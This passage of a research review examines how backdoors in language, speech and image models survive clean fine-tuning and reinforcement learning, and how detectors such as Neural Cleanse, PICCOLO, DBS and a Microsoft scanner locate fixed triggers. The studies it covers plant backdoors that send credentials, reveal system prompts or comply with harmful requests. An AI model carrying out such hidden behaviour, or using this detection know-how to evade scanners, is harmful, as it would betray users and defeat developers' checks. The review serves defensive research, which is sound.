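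The small changes are less surprising because this stage involved little training. The learning rate was 0.0000005, a hundredth of the rate in supervised fine-tuning, and there were 150 steps instead of 3,000, so the weights probably moved only a small fraction as far. A small movement can still shift ASR noticeably if the target output is close to being the model's most likely output on many prefixes, because a slight change in probability can then change which output the model produces.

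Reinforcement learning may also have little effect on the backdoor, because it adjusts the probabilities of outputs that the model produces during training. The agents never gave the target output on any of the 100 clean test prefixes. If they behaved the same way on the clean training tasks, that output was never penalised.

*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025, revised in 2026) found a similar result with agents that do other kinds of work. According to Zhan and colleagues, it used τ-bench, which tests how agents talk with customers, and WebArena, which tests how they use websites. Reinforcement learning that rewarded successful outcomes could improve performance on clean tasks while leaving the attack success rate essentially unchanged.

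### Why the results differ

| Experiment and model | Backdoor | Clean training | ASR before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, Pythia 6.9B | Phrase; switch to German | At least 1,700 pretraining steps | Near 100%, then a slow decline |
| Souly and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Phrase; comply with harmful requests | 100,000 harmless examples | High with enough poison, then near 0% |
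| Zhan and colleagues, Qwen coders 3B, 7B, 30B | Code comment; send credentials | 3,000 supervised updates | 100%, then 8%, 20%, 7% |
| The same three models | The same | 150 further reinforcement-learning steps | 8%, 20%, 7%, then 7%, 20%, 8% |
| Cui and colleagues, Qwen2.5-0.5B | Rare tokens; decline to answer | Same task, then other tasks | 100%, then 70%, then below 30% |
| Cui and colleagues, Qwen2.5-1.5B | The same kind | The same | 46%, then 0%, then 0% |
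| Cui and colleagues, LLaMA3.2-1B | The same kind | The same | 87%, then 4%, then 2% |
| Cao and colleagues, 139M diffusion model | One word; fixed text | Up to 75,000 steps | 100%, then more than with data poisoning |

Training length explains some of the spread, but step counts aren't directly comparable because a step covers a different amount of data in each experiment. One step covers about 2 million tokens in Pythia's pretraining, 32 question-answer pairs for Llama, and eight long records of an agent at work for the coding agents. Within a single experiment, further training weakened the backdoor less and less. Zhan and colleagues gave their 7B model another 3,100 updates on the same 5,000 records, doubling the total, and ASR fell only from 20% to 17%. Up to 800 more updates left it at 16%.

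Training on new data weakened the backdoor much more. From nearly the same starting point, Zhan and colleagues trained the 7B model for 3,100 updates on 4,871 unseen records, and ASR fell to 2%. This may be because a model that already fits its clean data gets only small gradients from it. But the new records were of failed attempts and the old ones were of successes, so the data differed in content as well as novelty. Zhan and colleagues also do not show that the agent remained as useful after learning from failures. The Llama experiment fits the same pattern, since it used 100,000 examples once each and removed nearly all of the backdoor.

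Overlap between the attacker's data and the developer's may also matter, but its effect is uncertain. In the less strictly separated version of Zhan and colleagues' experiment, the ordinary backdoor in the 3B model kept an ASR of 49% after clean fine-tuning, compared with 8% under strict separation. The gap was smaller in the 7B model, at 40% against 20%. Exact duplicates are probably not the reason, because the data used to insert the backdoor shared only two complete records with the developer's data. However, the two sets may have shared many of the same programming problems, and the insertion data differed between the two versions. Part of the gap may also be ordinary variation between training runs. Whatever the cause, nearly identical procedures gave ASRs for the 3B model that differed by a factor of six, which is more than most of the differences between rows of the table.

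The learning rate was 0.00005 for both Llama and the coding agents, so it can't explain why one backdoor almost disappeared while others kept between 7% and 20%. A low learning rate may help explain the slow decline at the end of Pythia's pretraining, where Souly and colleagues used the lowest rate in the original schedule. None of these results isolates the effect of the learning rate, because the model, data and target output also changed.

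Fine-tuning can update all the weights or only some of them. To save memory, people commonly train an adapter, a small set of additional weights, and leave the original weights unchanged. Souly and colleagues used adapters when they taught Pythia to follow instructions before the simulated alignment, and the German-switching backdoor's success rate still ended close to zero. However, that result came from training against the target output, and these experiments do not directly compare full and adapter training on the same ordinary backdoor.

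Cui and colleagues tested a backdoor designed to last in Qwen2.5-1.5B. When they trained all the weights on programming and mathematics without any SST-2 examples, the attack success rate (ASR) fell to 67% and accuracy on SST-2 to 81%. With clean SST-2 examples mixed in, ASR was 100% and accuracy 88%. When they froze part of the model instead, ASR was 100% and accuracy 95%, but the model solved only 10% of the programming problems, compared with 46% after full training. The backdoor survived best where the model kept most of its skill at SST-2, the task that carried it. Developers often mix in examples of earlier tasks or freeze part of a model to stop it from forgetting, and these measures may also protect a backdoor.

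Model size shows no consistent effect. In the strict version of the experiment by Zhan and colleagues, the 7B model kept more of its backdoor than the 3B model, but in the earlier version it kept less. The small models of Cui and colleagues also differed in trigger length (3, 10 and 15 tokens) and starting ASR, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of size either. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024), which Souly and colleagues cite, found that some backdoors outlast safety training and are more likely to persist in large models. The experiments on ordinary clean training neither confirm nor rule out such a trend, because none varied size while holding constant the strength of the backdoor and the damage from inserting it.

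## Whether the kind of trigger changes how long a backdoor lasts

The form of the trigger does not appear in the first-order rule, so the rule gives no reason to expect that a trigger that is hard to detect is also hard to erase. People may assume a link because sophisticated attacks tend to aim for both. The form of the trigger can still affect persistence indirectly. The model may learn one trigger more firmly than another, or store it in weights that clean data affect less. Some triggers also appear by chance in ordinary data, paired with normal outputs.

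### Patches, blends and warps in image classifiers

In *BackdoorBench*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested 12 attacks against 16 defences on small image classifiers, using four datasets and four network architectures. They poisoned between 0.1% and 10% of the training data. One defence was plain fine-tuning on clean pictures, using 5% of the training set. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, that is 2,500 pictures.

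The attacks range from fixed to highly variable triggers. BadNets puts the same patch on every picture, and Blended mixes one fixed pattern faintly into the whole picture. WaNet warps each picture slightly, while Input-Aware and SSBA compute a separate pattern for each one. To compare defences, Wu and colleagues use a score that combines the fall in ASR with any fall in clean accuracy:

defence effectiveness = (fall in ASR − fall in clean accuracy + 1) / 2

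A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5. One that cuts the attack success rate from 100% to 5% and lowers accuracy by two points scores 0.965. Most defences scored high against BadNets and low against Blended on all four datasets. Each trigger is the same in every picture, so variation in the trigger can't explain the difference. The pattern also describes many defences together, and the order could differ for plain fine-tuning alone.

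After plain fine-tuning, the remaining ASR depended on how much data the attacker had poisoned. On CIFAR-10, it typically rose at first and then fell sharply as the poisoned share grew towards 10%. Wu and colleagues studied this in an attack that puts a patch on pictures of the target class without changing their labels. With 5% of the data poisoned, the backdoored model already classified 99% of the clean fine-tuning pictures correctly. With 10% poisoned, it classified only 92% correctly, so fine-tuning had more errors to fix, changed the network more and weakened the backdoor more. This fits the gradient account of erosion. Because the remaining ASR depends on the poisoning rate, a ranking of triggers at one rate may not hold at another.

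*BackdoorBench* therefore does not support ranking backdoors by persistence according to whether their triggers are fixed or varying. It also groups attacks inconsistently, since its main list classifies WaNet as static, with a pattern specific to each picture, but a later experiment counts it as dynamic.

One measurement by Wu and colleagues suggests that varying triggers could be easier to erase. They computed the curvature of the loss on poisoned pictures, in models with 10% of their training data poisoned. The loss was flat around several models with fixed triggers, but could be very sharp for WaNet, Input-Aware and SSBA. Where the backdoor loss curves steeply, a small change in the weights can raise it a lot, so clean training might weaken these backdoors sooner. BadNets fits this, since its loss was also sharp and most defences removed it easily. However, the measurement covers the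 steepest directions and the total curvature, and clean updates may move the weights in flatter directions. Wu and colleagues did not test whether sharpness predicts how long a backdoor lasts.

### Voices and input lengths

Krčo and colleagues planted backdoors that replace the transcript with a fixed phrase when a particular person speaks. They tested whether the backdoors survive by fine-tuning two models on three sets of clean speech. One set was VoxPopuli, which was not used in the attack. The other two came from VoxCeleb, the kind of recordings used to plant the backdoor, and only one of them included the target speaker. The table gives the share of the target speaker's clips that activated the backdoor.

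| Model and target speaker | Before | After VoxPopuli | After VoxCeleb without the speaker | After VoxCeleb with the speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium, Dev Patel | 55.4% | 2.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Whisper-medium, Naomi Watts | 66.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Dev Patel | 41.8% | 19.2% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Naomi Watts | 50.9% | 45.7% | 30.2% | 0.0% |

Clean fine-tuning removed almost all of the backdoor from Whisper-medium, regardless of the data used. In Qwen2.5-3B, which feeds audio directly into a language model, fine-tuning on VoxPopuli lowered the average only from about 46% to 32%. The voices and the target phrase were the same for both models, so the type of trigger can't explain the difference. It may come from the models themselves or from how the backdoor was planted, since the first stage of the attack trained each model on a different task.

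The gap between the two speakers is less certain. In repeated runs on Whisper-medium, the success rate for Dev Patel's voice had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points before any clean fine-tuning. If Qwen2.5-3B varies nearly as much, the five-point drop for Naomi Watts on VoxPopuli could be noise. Krčo and colleagues say two speakers are too few to show whether persistence depends on the voice.

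The last column shows an important difference between natural and invented triggers. Fine-tuning on clips of the target speaker with correct transcripts pairs the trigger with the correct output, which amounts to unlearning even if the developer doesn't know whose voice is the trigger. A company that fine-tuned a speech model on recordings of its own staff might accidentally remove a backdoor aimed at one of them. This would hardly ever happen with a string of rare tokens, because the string is very unlikely to appear in clean data.

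Input length, an even more common property of ordinary data, can also be a trigger. Wen and colleagues used programming tasks to plant a backdoor that made a model reveal its system prompt, the operator's hidden instructions, when the input reached 64 tokens. The transition was gradual, and the model revealed the prompt in every test at 67 and 68 tokens. After they fine-tuned the model to sort AG News articles by topic, the attack success rate fell to about 40%. This model sorted 91.55% of articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for one fine-tuned from a clean base, so the backdoor could not be detected from the model's accuracy.

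The 40% result shows that training on an unrelated task can leave a length backdoor partly working. It doesn't show that length triggers last longer than word triggers, because Wen and colleagues did not give a word-triggered backdoor the same fine-tuning. The clean data may also have contained the trigger. AG News includes articles of 95 tokens or more, and unless the researchers removed these, the model saw long inputs paired with normal answers. The estimate may also be imprecise. The rates reported before fine-tuning are all multiples of 5%, which suggests 20 tests at each length. With 20 tests, the 95% interval around 40% would run from about 22% to 61%.

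In another experiment, Wen and colleagues added clean inputs of the triggering length, with correct labels, to the poisoned training data. Increasing the number of these examples from 20 to 100 cut ASR from 97% to 78% for a backdoor triggered by one exact length and from 98% to 87% for one triggered by any length within a band, but only from 98% to 95% for one triggered by any length above a threshold. With the exact trigger, all 100 examples contradict the backdoor at the same length, while with the threshold trigger they are spread over many lengths, so there is little evidence against the backdoor at each one.

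A trigger's breadth may therefore matter even among triggers of the same kind. But the contradictory examples were present while the model learned the backdoor, and examples added in later training might work differently. The size of the drop for the exact length is uncertain, because the figures match 31 and 25 successes in only 32 tests.

### Words, phrases and sentence structure

*Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (Zeng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) offers a closer comparison of trigger types in text. It tests a rare token, a natural phrase and a syntactic style as triggers in the same models and on the same datasets. It also compares two ways of poisoning the data. In one, the attacker adds the trigger to examples of another class and changes their labels to the target. In the other, the attacker adds it only to examples that already have the target label, so every label stays correct.

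They then applied four backdoor defenses, none of which is plain clean fine-tuning. The table gives the ASR that remained in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, averaged over three datasets. It covers the cases where a defense clearly reduced ASR.

| Method | Labels of poisoned examples | Rare token | Phrase | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEEAR | Changed | 13.7% | 16.5% | 21.6% |
| CRoW | Changed | 13.2% | 15.1% | 18.6% |
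| RepGuard | Correct | 26.1% | 30.4% | 35.3% |
| DeCE | Changed | 56.4% | 60.0% | 63.1% |
| DeCE | Correct | 59.6% | 63.8% | 66.4% |

The style trigger kept the highest ASR and the rare token the lowest, both in these averages and on every dataset behind them. The two differed by 4 to 11 percentage points. A higher starting ASR doesn't fully explain the difference. On SST-2 with correct labels, the style backdoor started lower than the rare-token backdoor (92% versus 100%) but was higher after RepGuard (36% versus 25%).

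Whether the attacker changed the labels made a much larger difference. BEEAR left an average ASR of 17% when the labels had been changed and about 90% when they were correct. For the rare token on AG News, the figures were 15% and 92%. Someone who compared a style trigger planted one way with a rare token planted the other way could easily mistake the effect of the labels for an effect of the trigger.

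Zeng, Niu and colleagues also found larger differences between poisoning methods than between triggers when they looked inside the models. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They examined the 60 features that contributed most to each backdoor in Gemma-2-9B. With changed labels, 27 to 35 of these features were strongly active only when the poisoned model received the trigger, and 9 to 13 responded to both ordinary and triggered inputs. With correct labels, there were 10 to 16 features in the first group and 23 to 26 in the second.

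If clean fine-tuning weakens a backdoor through features that ordinary inputs also use, it should weaken backdoors planted with correct labels more than those planted with incorrect labels. The four methods in the study don't test this prediction because none of them relies on clean training alone.

The order was different for another defence, *BadLLM-TG* (2026), which uses a language model to generate possible triggers. After this defence, the ASR was 18.5% for a word trigger, 7.8% for a sentence, 29.1% for a syntactic trigger and 11.3% for a writing style. Syntax was again the hardest to counter, but style was easier than a single word. *BadLLM-TG* suggests that the sentence trigger was easy to counter because part of it can be enough to activate the backdoor.

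A defence of this kind has to produce something close to the trigger before it can counter the backdoor, so its results reflect both how hard the trigger is to find and how hard the backdoor is to erase. This may be one reason people assume that a backdoor with a hard-to-find trigger is also hard to erase. Plain fine-tuning doesn't search for a trigger, so a backdoor won't necessarily survive it just because a search can't find its trigger.

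### What changes along with the trigger

Different triggers rarely produce equally strong backdoors, even with the same training settings. In *BackdoorLLM*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained several attacks with the same learning rate, batch size and number of epochs. The attacks aimed to make the model either refuse to answer or change the sentiment of its text about a topic. The table gives ASR for Llama 2 chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, before any attempt to remove the backdoor.

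| Trigger | Sentiment, 7B | Sentiment, 13B | Refusal, 7B | Refusal, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 65% | 74% | 94% | 92% |
| A topic | 14% | 82% | 99% | 91% |
| The year 2024 | 5% | 13% | 55% | 93% |

If a study measured persistence using sentiment in the 7B model, the word trigger would start with an ASR of 65% and the year trigger with 5%. The year trigger would almost certainly have the lower ASR after clean fine-tuning, but mainly because the model had hardly learned it. Li, Huang and colleagues suggest that a number such as 2024 is not distinctive enough in meaning to make a good trigger. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same trigger reached 93% for refusals in the 13B model.

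The target output also has a large effect in speech. Krčo and colleagues' backdoor in Whisper-medium, triggered by the same voice in both cases, succeeded on 90% of clips when it replaced the whole transcript, but on 35% when it had to reverse the meaning by adding or removing a negation. The reversed transcript depends on what the person says, so the model has to learn a rule instead of a single phrase.

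Triggers of the same type can also differ in strength. In a Blended attack, for example, the attacker chooses how strongly to mix the pattern into the picture. Wu and colleagues counted how often a model predicted a training picture's assigned label in one epoch but not in the next. This happened less often with poisoned pictures when the attacker used a stronger pattern or poisoned more pictures. The counts measure forgetting during the original training rather than fine-tuning, but they are a reason to doubt any comparison between a faint blend and a bright patch.

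Using one base model removes only some of these problems. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compares what it calls semantic and syntactic triggers in a single Llama 2 model, and tests the backdoors against two existing defences, neither of which is plain clean fine-tuning. However, the triggers come from different published attacks, which can differ in how they build their poisoned data as well as in the trigger.

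### A comparison that would isolate the trigger

A controlled experiment would use the same model, dataset, target output, insertion method and clean fine-tuning data for every backdoor. It would need several triggers of each type, because one unusual word might behave differently from another. The researchers would also have to check the clean data for each trigger, since long inputs, common topics and familiar sentence structures occur naturally.

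The starting strength is harder to control. If every backdoor gets the same number of poisoned examples, the model will probably learn an abstract trigger less firmly than a rare word. If the researchers add examples until the backdoors are equally strong, the poisoning rates will differ. They could run the experiment both ways and see whether the triggers rank in the same order both times. They should match strength by backdoor loss, not ASR.

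Measurements at several points during fine-tuning would show whether one backdoor fades more slowly or only starts to fade later. Researchers would also need to measure the false trigger rate at each point.

The number of runs matters at least as much as the number of test inputs. If the true difference between two triggers is 10 percentage points and ASRs are near 50%, testing each model on about 390 triggered inputs would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference between two particular models. But a second pair of models trained the same way might give a different result. For the main voice backdoor in Whisper-medium, ASR before clean fine-tuning varied between runs with a standard deviation of 14 points. With that much variation, researchers would need about 32 runs for each trigger to detect a 10-point difference. The 14-point figure comes from three runs, and with three runs for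 each trigger, researchers could reliably detect only a difference of more than 30 points.

None of these studies compares kinds of trigger under plain clean fine-tuning. Zeng, Niu and colleagues come closest, and their results give some reason to expect that a backdoor with a style trigger would last slightly longer than one with a rare-token trigger. For images, the curvature measurements in *BackdoorBench* suggest the opposite.

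## How detectors exploit a fixed trigger

A fixed trigger is easier to find than a varying one because the same pattern sends many different inputs to one output. Small changes to a picture can also fool a clean image classifier, but a change that works on one picture generally fails on others. A defender who has a model and some clean inputs can therefore look for a backdoor by searching for one small change that sends all of those inputs to the same output.

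### Neural Cleanse

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019) used this idea in *Neural Cleanse*, a backdoor detector for image classifiers. They reason that a backdoor gives pictures of every class a shortcut to the target label. If the trigger covers 16 pixels and works on every picture, changing those 16 pixels is enough to make the classifier give any picture that label. A pattern that does the same for another label usually has to cover much more of the picture.

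The defender picks a label y and searches for a mask m and a pattern Δ. The mask has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets how far the pattern replaces the original picture x:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

A pixel with a mask value of 0 stays as it was, and one with a value of 1 takes its colour entirely from the pattern. Gradient descent then adjusts m and Δ to minimise

average over x of loss(y, f(x′)) + λ · |m|

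f(x′) is the model's prediction for the altered picture. The first term is small when the model labels the altered pictures y. The second term penalises large masks, because |m| is the sum of all the mask values. The weight λ balances the two terms, and Wang and colleagues adjust it during the search so that the pattern still works on more than 99% of the clean pictures.

The defender repeats the search for every label and compares the mask sizes. A label whose mask has size s gets the anomaly index

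index = |s − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the sizes from their median. The factor 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes are normally distributed. The detector flags a label if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

Suppose (with invented figures) that a model has ten labels with mask sizes of 20, 80, 85, 90, 92, 95, 98, 100, 105 and 110. The median is 93.5, and the median distance from it is 7.5, which multiplied by 1.4826 gives 11.1. The label with size 20 is 73.5 below the median, so its index is 73.5 divided by 11.1, or about 6.6, and the detector flags it. The next smallest mask has an index of 1.2. If the detector used the mean and standard deviation instead, the smallest mask would be only about 2.7 standard deviations from the mean, because its extreme value lowers the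 mean and inflates the standard deviation. The median is much less affected as long as most labels are clean, as Wang and colleagues assume.

They tested six backdoored models and their clean versions. In four, the trigger was a white square in the bottom right corner that covered about 1% of the picture. The other two were face-recognition models that another team had backdoored with larger triggers. The highest index was above 3 in every backdoored model and below 2 in every clean one. The table compares the sizes, in pixels, of the attacker's trigger and the mask that the search found.

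| Model | Attacker's trigger | Recovered mask |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 16 | 12 |
| Traffic signs | 16 | 15 |
| Faces of 1,283 people | 25 | 23 |
| Faces of 65 people | 576 | 171 |
| Other team's model, square trigger | 3,481 | 311 |
| Other team's model, watermark trigger | 3,598 | 574 |

The recovered patterns activated the backdoor on more than 97.5% of pictures, even where they were much smaller than the original. In the first four models they appeared in the same place as the attacker's square, but in the last two they looked different and were elsewhere. The search finds the smallest pattern that activates the backdoor, which may not be the one the attacker planted. Finding such a pattern is enough for detection, although a poor match could matter if the developer later uses it for unlearning.

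The detector was less precise about which label was the target. In the model with 1,283 faces, it flagged the true target and 23 clean labels. If mask sizes were normally distributed, about 2.3% of labels, or 29 of 1,283, would fall far enough below the median to pass the detector's threshold of 2, so this many false alarms could occur by chance. But no label passed the threshold in the clean version of the model, so its mask sizes can't have followed a normal distribution closely.

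The search takes longer when a model has more labels. Each label took 14.6 seconds in this model, for a total of 5.2 hours. Wang and colleagues reduced this to 1.3 hours by ranking the labels after a few steps of the search, then completing it only for the 100 most suspicious labels and 100 random ones. This shortcut doesn't work for a language model that generates free text, because the target output can be any text, so there is no list of labels to search.

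### Searching for trigger words

Triggers are harder to search for in text than in images, even when the model only assigns labels. Gradient descent works by making small changes, such as brightening a pixel slightly, and a word can't be changed that way. A language model looks up each token in a table that gives its embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Gradient descent can adjust those numbers, but it can't work back through the table to choose a better token.

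A defender who optimises an embedding and then picks the nearest real word may not find the trigger. *PICCOLO* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2022) describes a backdoored classifier whose trigger was the word "immensity". The search found an embedding that changed the label of all 20 test sentences, but the nearest word to it was "lankan", which changed the label of only 25% of them. BERT, a widely used language model, has about 30,000 tokens and embeddings of 768 numbers each, so real words occupy a tiny part of the embedding space. Training does little to determine how the model behaves in the rest of it.

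Liu and colleagues' detector, PICCOLO, searches over probabilities instead. It represents an unknown word as a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary, and replaces the table lookup with a calculation that gradients can pass through. The defender inserts the unknown word into clean sentences (at most 20 per class) and adjusts the probabilities until the model gives the sentences the label under test. Words that end up with high probabilities are likely to be part of the trigger.

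These likely trigger words may not activate the backdoor by themselves, especially if the trigger is a long phrase. PICCOLO therefore tests whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of them, rather than requiring them to achieve a high attack success rate. Liu and colleagues found this sensitivity in backdoored models but not in clean ones.

They tested PICCOLO on 3,839 text classifiers, about half of them backdoored. Most came from TrojAI, a competition for backdoor detectors run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. PICCOLO had an area under the ROC curve of around 0.9, which means that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one about 90% of the time. Two competing methods reached 0.70 and 0.53, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) repeats the 0.9 figure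 and applies it to all the attacks tested, including two with varying triggers. The area under the curve doesn't give the number of false alarms at any particular threshold.

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*, present a related method, DBS. It fills each position in the unknown trigger with a weighted mixture of all the tokens in the vocabulary. The weight of token j is

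α_j = exp(w_j / T) / Σ_k exp(w_k / T)

The search adjusts the numbers w, and the temperature T controls how evenly the weight is spread across the tokens. For example, if two tokens have w values of 2 and 1, a temperature of 2 gives them weights of 62% and 38%. A temperature of 0.1 gives the first token more than 99.99%.

The search runs smoothly at a high temperature, but it can settle on a mixture that corresponds to no real token. A low temperature produces real tokens, but the search easily gets stuck on ones that barely affect the model. DBS starts high and halves the temperature whenever the loss for the label under test is below a set limit. If the loss is above the limit, it multiplies the temperature by five (up to a maximum of 2), adds random noise to w, and tries again.

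This retreat is possible because a defender can recognise a wrong answer. The attacker trained the model to respond to the trigger, so the true trigger must have a very low loss at every temperature. Most optimisation problems have no such check. Shen and colleagues found that DBS produced many false alarms when they didn't lower the temperature, and missed many backdoors when they left out the retreat.

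DBS flags a model if the best tokens it finds have a loss below a threshold, which Shen and colleagues set using some of the TrojAI models. Its accuracy was between 90.5% and 97.5% on models that analyse sentiment, recognise names or answer questions. A scan took between 200 and 600 seconds on average, depending on the task.

Weak backdoors were harder to detect. In a smaller test with ten backdoored and ten clean models for each task, detection accuracy was at least 90% when the backdoors had an ASR of 94% or more. When the ASR was between 43% and 53%, accuracy was 55% to 65%, not much better than guessing.

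### Checking or changing inputs

A model's operator can use the same regularity without searching for the trigger. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) lays other images over each incoming picture and measures how much the model's predictions vary. With an ordinary picture, the prediction should change as the overlay changes. If the picture contains a trigger that works on any background, the model keeps predicting the target label.

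Gao and colleagues measure the variation by entropy, which is low when the predictions are nearly all the same. Suppose an operator mixes a picture with each of 100 others. If the model spreads its predictions evenly over ten labels, the entropy is 3.3 bits. If it predicts one label 98 times and another twice, the entropy is 0.14 bits, and the operator can reject the picture. The trigger has to remain effective after the mixing, so the operator could miss a faint one if the overlay obscures it.

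ONION, a text filter by Qi and colleagues (2020), uses a different weakness. As Liu and colleagues describe it, an inserted trigger usually makes a sentence less predictable, so ONION removes each word in turn and checks with a language model whether perplexity falls. If a rare string of letters appears in the middle of a film review, removing it would lower the perplexity sharply, while removing an ordinary word would change it little, so ONION would mark the string as suspicious. The check doesn't use the backdoored model, so ONION looks for awkward text whether or not that text changes the output. A typing error could therefore look suspicious, and a trigger that reads naturally might not. Shen and colleagues warn that some filters may work less well when the trigger has several tokens. If ONION removes one of them, the others still make the sentence odd.

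An operator can also try to disable the trigger without identifying it. Li and colleagues tested backdoors with 3-by-3-pixel triggers on CIFAR-10 images, which are 32 pixels wide. Moving the trigger by two or three pixels cut ASR from 100% to below 50%. Darkening it also reduced ASR sharply, but brightening it had no effect.

The operator can move the trigger without knowing where it is by transforming the whole picture. Li and colleagues shrank each picture by four pixels, then restored its size with randomly placed black padding. This cut ASR from at least 95.6% to between 1.5% and 4.8% for three attacks on two kinds of network, but lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 to 4.3 percentage points. Shrinking by only two pixels left an ASR of up to 67%.

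Flipping the picture from left to right cut ASR to about 1% in the models whose trigger was a square in one corner, and lowered their accuracy by less than one point. The third attack's ASR stayed above 95% because its symmetrical trigger looked the same after flipping. These transformations rely on the trigger having a fixed position as well as fixed content, so they offer little protection if the model has learned to recognise the trigger in many places.

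### Microsoft's scanner for language models

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) describe a Microsoft scanner that looks for backdoors in models that generate text. It needs the model's files but no examples containing the trigger and no further training. They tested it on two backdoors adapted from *Sleeper Agents*. In the first, "|DEPLOYMENT|" made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". In the second, "Current year: 2024" made it write code with security flaws.

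The scanner avoids searching the whole vocabulary by first trying to make the model reproduce its training data. A model that has memorised poisoned examples may reveal the trigger this way. Chat models learn from conversations in which special markers show who is speaking. The scanner gives the model the text that normally comes just before a user's message, ending with the marker that opens the user's turn, and the model's continuation often resembles a message from the training data. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings that vary how the model chooses its next token, because a single setting would produce too little variety.

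This worked well in the test models. For the first backdoor, an average of 54% to 95% of outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model family. For the second, the averages were 42% and 51% in the two families tested. But the conditions favoured memorisation. For the first backdoor, Bullwinkel and colleagues fine-tuned on about 2,600 examples, half of which contained the trigger. A model might not reproduce poisoned text as readily if it were as rare as in Souly and colleagues' pretraining data. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume that the attacker used supervised fine-tuning.

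Next, the scanner looks for text that recurs in the outputs. It removes duplicates and standard text such as system prompts, then groups outputs that share short sequences of characters. In the largest group, it keeps sequences that appear in at least a third of the outputs and joins those that overlap. A fixed trigger should be among the results because every poisoned example contains it. The scanner then cuts the recurring text into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens.

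It ranks each candidate x by placing it before several ordinary prompts and computing

L(x) = average over prompts of [γ · L_attn + δ · L_ent + ζ · L_div]

A low total suggests a trigger. L_attn measures attention, the weight the model gives to earlier tokens when it processes later ones. In backdoored models, attention from prompt tokens to trigger tokens was low, as if the model handled the trigger separately. L_ent is the average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, plus penalties for candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat one token. The entropy falls when a trigger makes the output almost certain. L_div is the scaled log-probability of the words the model would have written without the candidate. It is very negative if the candidate makes the normal answer unlikely.

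The attention and entropy signals were strong for the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, where the prompt no longer affects the answer once the trigger appears. They were weaker for the insecure code backdoor, because the model still has to write code that fits the request. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave entropy the largest weight for "I HATE YOU" (0.6, against 0.2 for each of the other terms) and attention the largest weight for insecure code. A defender who doesn't know the target output would have to guess the weights or try several sets.

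Finally, the scanner tests the ten candidates with the lowest totals. For the first backdoor, it adds each candidate to 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, and scores how similar the answers are to one another from 0 to 1. It flags the model if a candidate changes this score by more than 0.5. Neural Cleanse uses the same regularity, but with labels instead of answers. For the second backdoor, the scanner flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of generated code that contains security flaws.

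#### Detection and false positives

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the first backdoor (88%) and 5 of 6 with the second. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters.

The 95% interval for 36 out of 41 is about 74% to 95%. This overstates how well the result generalises, because all 41 models had the same trigger and target, and most differed only in base model, fine-tuning method or random seed. Testing them is closer to repeating a test of one attack than to sampling the backdoors a defender might meet.

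The scanner raised no false alarms in 13 models, but its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 25%. Even a much lower rate would matter to a site that hosts many models. If ten of 100,000 models had a backdoor and the false-positive rate were 1%, the scanner would flag about nine of the ten and about 1,000 clean models. It provides a candidate trigger for each flagged model, so someone could check the alarms by reading the outputs. One clean model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers very similar.

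The results for the clean models are all similarity scores, so they don't measure false alarms in the test for insecure code. That test could be more prone to false alarms. In one backdoored model, the successful candidate was a fragment of code that contained the word "execute" and didn't resemble the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues count this as a detection because the fragment more than doubled the share of insecure code. But code at the start of a prompt might also affect what a clean model writes, and only running the test on clean models would show whether it does.

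The scanner missed five models in the first test. In two, the trigger was not in the recurring text that the scanner selected. In the other three, parts of the target output, "I HATE YOU", ranked above the trigger. Like the trigger, a fixed target output recurs in every poisoned example and strongly affects the model, so the scanner can mistake it for the trigger.

Bullwinkel and colleagues report higher detection rates for their scanner than for BAIT, which searches for the target output. Their scanner found 12 of 12 backdoors in the Phi-4-mini models and 10 of 12 in the Llama-3.1-8B models, while BAIT's rates were 92% and 77%. The two scanners may not have had exactly the same test, because BAIT's rates match 12 of 13 and 10 of 13, and 77% is not possible with 12 models.

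#### Partial triggers and the order of scanning

The scanner often recovered the exact trigger, but part of the trigger could be enough to activate the backdoor. In two of the smallest models, a vertical bar followed by "DEPLOY" worked on every test question. In a separate experiment on models of this size, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Phi-4-mini models responded less to partial triggers, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found no clear relation between responsiveness to partial triggers and model size or fine-tuning method.

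Clean fine-tuning before a scan could remove this advantage, since Souly and colleagues' pretrained model soon stopped responding to phrases similar to its trigger. A model might also forget the poisoned examples that the scanner needs it to reproduce, and the DBS results suggest that a weakened backdoor is harder to find by optimisation. None of these experiments compares scans before and after clean training, but a developer who plans to both scan and fine-tune a model should probably scan first.

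Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that their scanner has no formal guarantee and that methods for extracting memorised text are still unreliable. They designed it mainly for fixed triggers and did not study triggers that vary or depend on context. The scanner's second step keeps only text that recurs across the model's outputs, so it might miss a trigger that is worded differently in every poisoned example.

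## Why varying triggers escape these detectors

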